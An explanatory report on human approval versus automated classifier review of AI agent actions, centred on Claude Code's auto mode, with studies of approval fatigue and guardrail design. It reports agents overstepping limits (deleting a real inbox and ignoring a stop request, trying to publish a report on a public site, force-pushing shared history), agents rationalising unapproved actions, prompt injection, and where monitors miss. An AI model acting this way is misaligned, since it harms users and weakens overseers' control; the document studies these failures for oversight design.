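# Human sign-off and fully automated AI approval in security and legal review

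## What a human sign-off is for, and when it could be dropped

Human sign-off means that a decision does not take effect until a named person approves it. Much security and legal work depends on it. For example, an engineer approves a code change before it reaches customers, and a lawyer signs a brief before it goes to court. AI systems now do a good deal of the checking before these approvals. Some can also make the final decision, and organisations and lawmakers disagree about when such a decision may take effect without a person's approval.

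Requirements for a human reviewer are already common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty United States government policies call for human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as today's default, and many expected to loosen it as confidence in the systems grows.

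A coding agent is an AI program that carries out software tasks over many steps. While tidying a server, it might propose a command that deletes a folder. Usually the agent pauses until a developer clicks "approve", but the pause isn't technically necessary. A second program could score the command for risk and let it run, and the folder would be deleted before anyone had read the request.

In a real legal example from before today's AI agents, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used an automated system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, the system flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. It then charged them with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared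 with 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and 44% is still a high error rate. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

### In the loop, on the loop and fully automated

With a human in the loop, each decision waits for a person's sign-off, while with a human on the loop, decisions take effect at once and a person monitors them and can intervene. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) explain the difference in terms of cause and effect. A person in the loop is a gate, because no decision comes out without their contribution, while a person on the loop is a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. For example, an engineer is a gate if an agent can deploy new code only after they approve it, and a switch if the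 code goes live automatically and they have ten minutes to pull it back, though the screen may look almost the same in both cases. A mandatory approval remains a gate even when the approver clicks through it without reading, which is why Baum and Laux hold that an attentive monitor can protect people better than a perfunctory approver.

A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without a person having considered that particular case. The term applies to single decisions, so it can describe many of the decisions made in an on-the-loop arrangement. If the person monitoring looks at 50 out of 1,000 product launches, the other 950 are fully automated.

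The final state is the result an AI system leaves when it stops, such as merged code, an approved launch or a classified document. Approving it is separate from approving the steps that led to it. A developer may click through forty commands without reading the program they produced, or read the program carefully after ignoring the commands.

Writers on AI use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these set-ups and for looser ones. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase makes systems seem safe without specifying what the person does. Working out the person's role requires asking what the approval is supposed to achieve.

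### Four functions of a sign-off

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, several of which are unrelated to accuracy. Four functions seem to matter most for security and legal decisions.

The obvious purpose of a human sign-off is to catch errors. The machine can be wrong about the facts, or its answer can be right in general but wrong for the case at hand. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion is available, applied to a patient whose religion forbids one. People may also correct a bias that the system absorbed from its data. Unlike the other purposes of sign-off, error-catching can be described fairly well with two numbers. The miss rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless items that a reviewer stops. If both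 rates can be measured for a person and for a machine, the two reviewers can be compared.

A sign-off also gives a decision authority. A decision binds a company or a public body only if it comes from someone entitled to make it, and being right doesn't give anyone that entitlement. A practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. That rule excludes an on-the-loop system however well it performs.

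The signature also settles in advance who will answer for a mistake. Crootof and colleagues think this can be fair when the signer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the signer becomes what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for events outside their control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe this as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Theories of responsibility differ on how much responsibility such a person can bear.

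Finally, a sign-off gives the affected person someone to challenge. A claimant accused of fraud wants to hear the reasons, tell their own side and have somebody change the result. European data-protection law includes a right to obtain human intervention, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the right comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of a student whose enquiry an AI system has misrouted. A staff member clicking "approve" somewhere inside the university does little for the student, who needs a visible way to contest the outcome and a person with the power to fix it.

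A machine may perform the first of these functions but not the other three. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) might let through half as many dangerous code changes as the engineers it replaces, but it has no standing to bind the company, a court can't discipline it, and a customer who loses data has nobody to argue with. Conversely, an engineer who approves everything unread catches nothing but still supplies a name and formal authority.

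The last three functions, however, need not all happen at the moment of approval. A manager can delegate authority beforehand through a written policy, a company can accept liability for a whole class of decisions, and an appeals officer can hear complaints afterwards. But an appeal comes after the harm. The Michigan claimants had already lost wages before anyone heard their complaints. The delay matters much less for a folder that the company can restore from backup in a minute.

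### Three positions

One position is that a person must approve every consequential decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, argue that in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice AI should support professional judgment and never replace it, because decisions there involve ethical complexity and human dignity as well as prediction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, don't demand approval for everything, but they give a practical argument for human checks. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and reviewing only the output misses some kinds of error. Somebody therefore has to watch while the agent works. The standard reply is that people asked to approve a stream of mostly harmless requests stop paying attention, which is known as approval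 fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues accept this and add that people who rely on automation lose the skill they would need to correct it. They would redesign the reviewer's job to include rotation, training and deliberate pauses at important points. On this view, fatigue is a reason to improve the conditions of review rather than remove the reviewer, because no test has shown that a machine has the judgment that would be lost.

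Others hold that automation should decide wherever it measurably beats the reviewers it replaces. They compare it with reviewers as they work in practice, hurried and sometimes bored, and argue that if a machine lets through fewer harmful items, insisting on a person means accepting extra harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a preprint by an independent researcher, endorses this reasoning for cases where the truth eventually becomes known, such as bank fraud. There, human and machine predictions can be checked against what happened, and the better predictor should be used. Turan excludes cases in which "too risky" is a matter of judgment. To see how contested such judgments are, Turan had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three reviewers with different temperaments. Their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0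 is chance), and the pragmatic reviewer marked 87 actions as safe while the cautious one marked 45. The reviewers were simulated and one author chose deliberately hard cases, so the figure is only suggestive. Still, showing that a machine beats people at a task requires knowing the right answers, which are easier to establish for fraud than for many legal questions.

The remaining position is that people should approve the rules, limits and exceptions instead of each case. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight, in which people decide beforehand what a system may do, inspect how it behaves and revise the limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple version in which an agent asks a person if its chance of success looks too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. The case for this approach is partly that reviewers have limited time.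 In an example from *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for the fragile one. Escalation, which means passing a case from an automated reviewer to a person, still depends on a program to detect exceptional cases, and that program makes mistakes too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 needless escalations per million harmless actions, possibly far more than the number of real problems. A case that the rule writers didn't foresee may raise no alarm.

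### The expected cost of a review

Part of this disagreement is arithmetic. The expected cost per item of any reviewer, human or machine, is

C = d·m·L + (1−d)·f·B + r

Here d is the share of items that are harmful, m is the reviewer's miss rate and L is the loss from a miss, so d·m·L is the average loss from harm that gets through. The reviewer wrongly blocks a fraction f of the harmless share, 1−d, and each false block costs B. The last term, r, is the cost of the review itself, including the delay.

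*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler, related formula. An AI agent estimates the probability that it is right and hands the case to a person if the estimate is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure. The paper's model counts the person's answer as correct by definition, while the formula above also includes a miss rate for the person.

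An invented example shows how the terms trade off. One item in a thousand is harmful (d = 0.001), and a false block costs $20. A careful person misses 10% of harmful items, wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones and costs $15 per review. A machine misses 20%, wrongly blocks 0.4% and costs $0.05 per review. The table also includes the cost of no review, which lets every harmful item through.

| Loss from a miss | Person | Machine | No review |
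|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $20.20 | $10.13 | $50.00 |
| $500,000 | $65.20 | $100.13 | $500.00 |

The machine misses twice as many harmful items as the person in both rows, yet it costs half as much when each missed item causes a $50,000 loss. Human review costs about $15.07 more per item in time and false blocks, and it stops one extra harmful item in every 10,000 items reviewed. The person therefore becomes cheaper than the machine only when the loss from a missed item exceeds about $150,700 ($15.07 ÷ 0.0001).

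A guardrail, meaning a technical or procedural limit on what a system can do or what its errors can cost, reduces L. Suppose a company releases each code change to a small group of customers first and reverses it automatically if faults appear. If that cuts the loss from a bad change from $500,000 to $50,000, the machine becomes the cheaper reviewer even though it is no better at reviewing. In a related proposal for software teams, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy as a budget that depends on money, human attention and risk, where risk includes how reversible an action is and how far the damage can spread. For a fraud system, the equivalent might be a rule against touching anyone's wages until the agency has reached that person. In the invented example, once a guardrail holds the loss below about $16,900, human review costs more than no review. The machine is still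 worth running until the loss falls to about $160.

The calculation is just as sensitive to the person's miss rate. At a loss of $500,000, the person is the better choice only while missing fewer than about 17% of harmful items, so fatigue that raised the miss rate from 10% to 17% would erase the person's advantage. Turan simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to 20%. When every action was sent to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, but it illustrates how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe.

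### What the formula leaves out

The only benefit the formula includes is catching errors. It omits authority, responsibility and the chance to challenge a decision. It treats delay only as a drawback, although Crootof and colleagues observe that slowing a fast system down is sometimes the reason for adding a person.

Its inputs are also hard to know. If one item in a thousand is harmful, a company would have to label 100,000 items correctly to find about a hundred harmful ones. If the machine then missed twenty of the hundred, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Across that range, the switching point in the example falls from roughly $750,000 to $84,000, so even a test this large would not settle the choice at $500,000. The machine's stated confidence is a poor substitute for testing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, none of them among the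 most capable now available, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. One model's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80%, was close to the actual 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

An attacker who learns what a reviewer tends to let through will send more of it, which raises both the share of requests that are harmful and the share of harmful requests that the reviewer misses. An attacker can also exhaust a human reviewer with harmless requests. Rates measured on last year's ordinary traffic are a poor guide to the effect of either tactic, and this problem matters more in security than in most legal review.

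Errors may also repeat. The formula gives an average per item, which is the same whether a thousand mistakes are scattered or share one cause. Human reviewers in a group tend to make different mistakes, while a flawed program repeats the same one in every case of the same kind until somebody notices. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to an Associated Press report cited by Crootof and colleagues.

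Whoever chooses the reviewer also decides which losses to count. If a miss costs $500,000 but only $50,000 of that falls on the company, the company will compare $20 per item for a person with $10 for the machine and pick the machine. If it counted everyone's losses, the person would cost $65 per item and the machine $100. Most of the added loss falls on customers, claimants or opposing parties who had no say in the choice.

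## Do people catch dangerous commands? Manual approval against a classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, the default for most users was that a person had to approve a command before it ran. A classifier now makes most of these decisions. To justify the change, Anthropic published how often people and the classifier each missed the same dangerous commands, a comparison that few organisations have made.

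### What the developer sees

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (lines of text that tell the operating system what to do) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer reads the proposed action and approves it, rejects it or tells Claude Code to stop asking about it.

Even a small job can produce many such requests. To fix one bug, an agent might edit two files, install a missing package, run the tests, edit a file again, rerun the tests and save the result to the project's history. That is seven approvals, so six bugs would take about forty. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which "defeats the point of being faster".

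A developer can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. A developer would have to open the script to judge it. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 incidents. In another 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports can't show how often prompts fail, since they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

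### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably safe.

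If most requests are safe, a high approval rate is weak evidence about whether people catch dangerous commands. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A developer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of commands. Real users reject about 3%, presumably because they want something done differently. Someone who rejected 3% of commands at random would have the same approval rate. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people became less careful or that the agent started proposing better commands.

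Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was almost as high among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) as among those who didn't (67%). Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The share was 70% among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which makes it less likely that the gap arose only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

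Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Both surveys relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, so measuring how many dangerous commands they miss would require testing them with dangerous commands.

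### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

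The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
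| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the classifier and the person allowed it, the number of dangerous commands getting through would fall from 116 to 110. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, people should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

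Nobody has tested this combination, and the testers' answers may be a poor guide to it because the testers worked without a classifier. A developer who knows that a program has already screened a command might click even faster, especially since dangerous commands would be much rarer. The combination would also keep every prompt, so it wouldn't relieve the fatigue they cause.

The study is probably the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue in a coding agent. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

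But fatigue explains only a small part of the low catch rate. Turan's simulated reviewer, described in the previous section, started out fully reliable, whereas these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands while still fresh. Even if rest and rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for human overseers, had kept everyone that fresh throughout, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 86% to about 83%. Something about the prompts, the task or the testers' motivation made them miss most dangerous commands from the start.

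### Testers with nothing to lose

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier and benefits commercially when the agent runs with fewer interruptions. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes the unreported details more important. Anthropic hasn't published the dangerous commands or said how many different ones it used. If the study reused ten commands, its 1,053 sessions would be a large test of people but a very small test of the classifier. Nor did Anthropic report how often either reviewer blocked harmless commands in the study. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (Anthropic measured the classifier's false blocks separately, on its own employees' work.)

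The testers also had no stake in the code. Those who approved a dangerous command in a disposable environment may have been inattentive, or they may have reasonably judged that nothing there was worth protecting. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers working on their own company's systems might well have caught more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

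It's hard to say how much more. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful if anything. And high stakes don't guarantee attention. For six of the seven action types in Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

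The study is also limited because it compared the classifier with habitual clicking and had no group instructed to read every command carefully. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that for people who do review every action carefully, the classifier is "arguably a regression". In the August announcement, it recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. A careful reviewer would need to catch more than 89% of dangerous commands to beat the classifier, and nobody has measured whether careful reviewers do.

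In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents, ran tests and inspected the results, yet they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A hidden fault in finished work is arguably harder to spot than a command to delete a database, so this result shouldn't be read as an estimate for permission prompts. Still, it makes it risky to assume that people who review actively will catch problems.

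### Independent evidence

No independent team appears to have repeated the tester study. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted its general conclusion because he thinks constant approval requests clearly don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) stressed that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. His example of a likely failure is a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The command would look like ordinary preparation, and a person reading the prompt would have little more information than the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate for the classifier than Anthropic had reported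 in March, but it doesn't show how well people do.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest independent test of human approval. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

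That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and the whole session took about eleven minutes. Nearly two in five actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to keep reading. The actions were also much less dramatic than destroying a database, and some were arguably helpful. For example, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which feature of a prompt matters most, but they do suggest that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on how much people catch.

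Yan also tested having a language model review the actions first. The model let eight actions run and escalated ten, including all seven cases of overreach. People then approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. People weren't noticeably more selective when they saw fewer prompts and a higher proportion were bad. If the model had blocked the actions it escalated, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

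This matters when a person has the final say over a classifier's warnings. Suppose every command the classifier blocked in Anthropic's study had gone to a tester for a final decision, and the tester had answered as before. Only the 137 commands that both rejected would have been stopped, and 916 would have run, slightly more than with people alone. A clear warning would probably make people more cautious, but they could still overturn correct blocks as well as incorrect ones. Claude Code partly avoids this by telling the agent to find another route after a block. It returns to asking the user about each action only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

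### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of review in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

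Unlike the testers, these users were working on real projects and had a stake in the outcome. But they chose their own approval mode, possibly because of the work they were doing. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for the projects where a mistake could do the most damage. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if the human reviewers were just as good as the classifier.

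The percentages also depend on how many sessions of each type the pipeline flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, serious unrequested harm would be found in about 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 classifier sessions, reversing the comparison. The published figures don't rule out a difference that large in flagging rates, though there is no particular reason to expect one.

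Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty, because it may miss some of the same harms as the classifier and so make the classifier look better than it is. It would help to have people grade a sample without knowing which mode each session had used. For now, the comparison modestly supports the tester study, since its results are in the same direction and its setting has different weaknesses.

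### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a command

Claude Code users reject only 3% of single commands but 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and describes the changes it intends to make, then waits for approval before editing anything.

Many of the plan rejections are probably closer to editing a draft than to catching a danger, because users ask for an ordinary revision by choosing "No, keep planning". Plans may also contain more that deserves changing. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people are thirteen times better at reviewing plans. Like the 97% approval rate, it can't measure accuracy without a record of which plans deserved rejection. It does show that people are willing to disagree with the agent when the question is about what they want.

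This fits what developers report about their own interventions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A classifier may be as good as a developer at recognising a destructive line of code, but the developer knows best what they meant. In interviews with 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) also found that developers set limits and planned with the agent before it acted, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its work afterwards.

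It might therefore make sense for people to approve the plan and the final state while a classifier screens the commands in between. In Claude Code, a user can already approve a plan and let the classifier handle the steps that follow. But a plan doesn't cover what the agent improvises when something goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A plan to "share the report" would have looked harmless, but the classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

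Developers also want agents to keep asking some questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These situations are rarer than routine commands, and the person often knows something the agent doesn't.

Moving decisions earlier doesn't always work, though. Yan had a third group of 35 participants write standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting and private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, whereas a plan requires a decision about a specific piece of work. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, well below the 60% in the group that reviewed every action. Participants had explicitly approved about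 nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but it suggests that approving rules isn't always safer than approving cases.

### The change of default

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without manual approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules covering programs such as Python. These rules are nearly as permissive, because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with standing rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

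Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% would include a developer who turned off prompts for one harmless test command and still reviewed the others.

In sessions without prompts, nobody reviews the actions, so a classifier can be an improvement even if it catches less than an inattentive person would. Auto mode, the setting in which the classifier reviews actions, also restores some control by suspending the broadest standing rules. The case for the classifier is weaker for the minority of users who did read each request, because the new default removes their review, which no study has shown to be worse than the classifier's.

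Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional research preview. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but enterprise customers and users of cloud providers still had to opt in at that point. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic generally left existing preferences in place. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

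Under the new default, most of the classifier's approvals are fully automated decisions. A developer can still watch and interrupt, but has fewer natural occasions to do so. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This saves developers time, which is part of the product's appeal, but it also gives an agent longer to pursue a misunderstanding before anyone notices.

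On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It noted that the data in its August article applied specifically to Claude Code. A study of shell commands is weak evidence about an assistant that does other kinds of work, where the harmful action may be a message sent to the wrong person. Yan's experiment with email, purchases and private data is closer to that setting, and the people approving each action in that experiment blocked more than half of the overreach.

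## How guardrails change what needs approval: sandboxes, automated reviewers and fixed prohibitions

Auto mode replaces a person with a classifier, but it also relies on fixed rules. Some rules let most actions run before the classifier checks them, and others forbid certain actions whatever the classifier would have decided. In an engineering post on containment, Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. The company has put most of its effort into limits, partly because any probabilistic reviewer will miss something. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both combine limits with an automated reviewer, but they divide the work between the two differently.

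### One action in auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history), a request that began a real incident in Anthropic's internal log. The agent first searches the project to see which branches are in use. Searching and reading can't change anything, so they are on a fixed list of safe tools that run immediately, without going through the classifier. The agent then updates a file in the project folder that mentions the branches. Edits inside the project also skip the classifier, because version control (software that records a project's saved states) lets the developer inspect and undo them.

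Next, the agent tries to delete every branch on the shared server whose name fits a pattern. Shell commands like this go to the classifier, as do web requests and changes outside the project folder. The classifier first gives a quick one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to allow, the command runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final. It should block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion can't easily be undone, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

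When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than work around the block. It might list the branches and ask which ones to delete. The limit of three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session stops an agent from trying indefinitely without a person noticing, but only if someone is there. In March 2026, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action still didn't run but the agent carried on working. Repeated blocks therefore no longer lead to escalation in an overnight job with no way to ask a person.

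Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which makes it harder to tell what the user authorised. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while it is still recognisable as the first agent's choice. It then checks the second agent's actions and reviews the work again before the first agent receives the results.

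### Fixed prohibitions and spoken ones

Developers can write deny rules, which block matching commands in every mode without consulting the classifier. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineers use them to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. According to Anthropic, the classifier makes its decisions within those limits.

Auto mode also has "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier is not allowed to approve these, even if the user asks. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier has to recognise the action as a data leak, so a hard deny is less certain to block it than a rule that matches the command itself.

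Most default blocks are more flexible. They include blocks on deploying to production, overwriting shared project history (a "force push") and merging a code change that no human has approved. The user can lift many of them by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. To allow a force push, for example, the user must name the branch. The permission normally covers one action. When the classifier blocks an unapproved merge, it is enforcing a human sign-off that belongs at a later stage, not replacing it.

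A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier will then block pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Yan describes a different agent that a safety researcher had told to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

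### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete the shared branches might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier. Without that sentence, the classifier has to check the user's messages for approval.

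Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of files and web pages, from what the classifier reads. An attacker can plant instructions in this text to hijack the agent, a tactic known as prompt injection. Removing the text keeps those instructions from reaching the classifier directly. A separate program scans the text and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

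In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the actions, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine without the results whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some context. The classifier now receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code also checks for such changes itself and passes on the result, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

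### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic published results for the first pass alone and for the complete process.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass greatly reduces false blocks but makes the classifier somewhat less safe. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second pass would prevent about 810 false blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. That is a good trade unless one miss does more harm than roughly 780 false blocks. Since a false block usually leads only to a retry, the trade seems reasonable for routine coding, but it could be a bad one for an agent with access to a production database.

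The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 overreaching actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because Anthropic drew it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, which leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The synthetic leaks give a narrower range, about 4% to 7%, but the classifier may miss real attempts at a different rate.

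In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent tries to overwrite the shared history with a force push. The classifier identifies the force push but allows it because the user's instruction seems related. The user had asked for a tidier proposal but had not agreed to overwriting the history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but none of the versions it tried gained more than it lost.

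The same command can be allowed or forbidden depending on what the user authorised, so a better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't solve this problem. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests automated reviewers on such cases, including a refund that is allowed under an active delegation but forbidden once somebody revokes the delegation. Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In one test, the second reviewer removed one wrong approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests.

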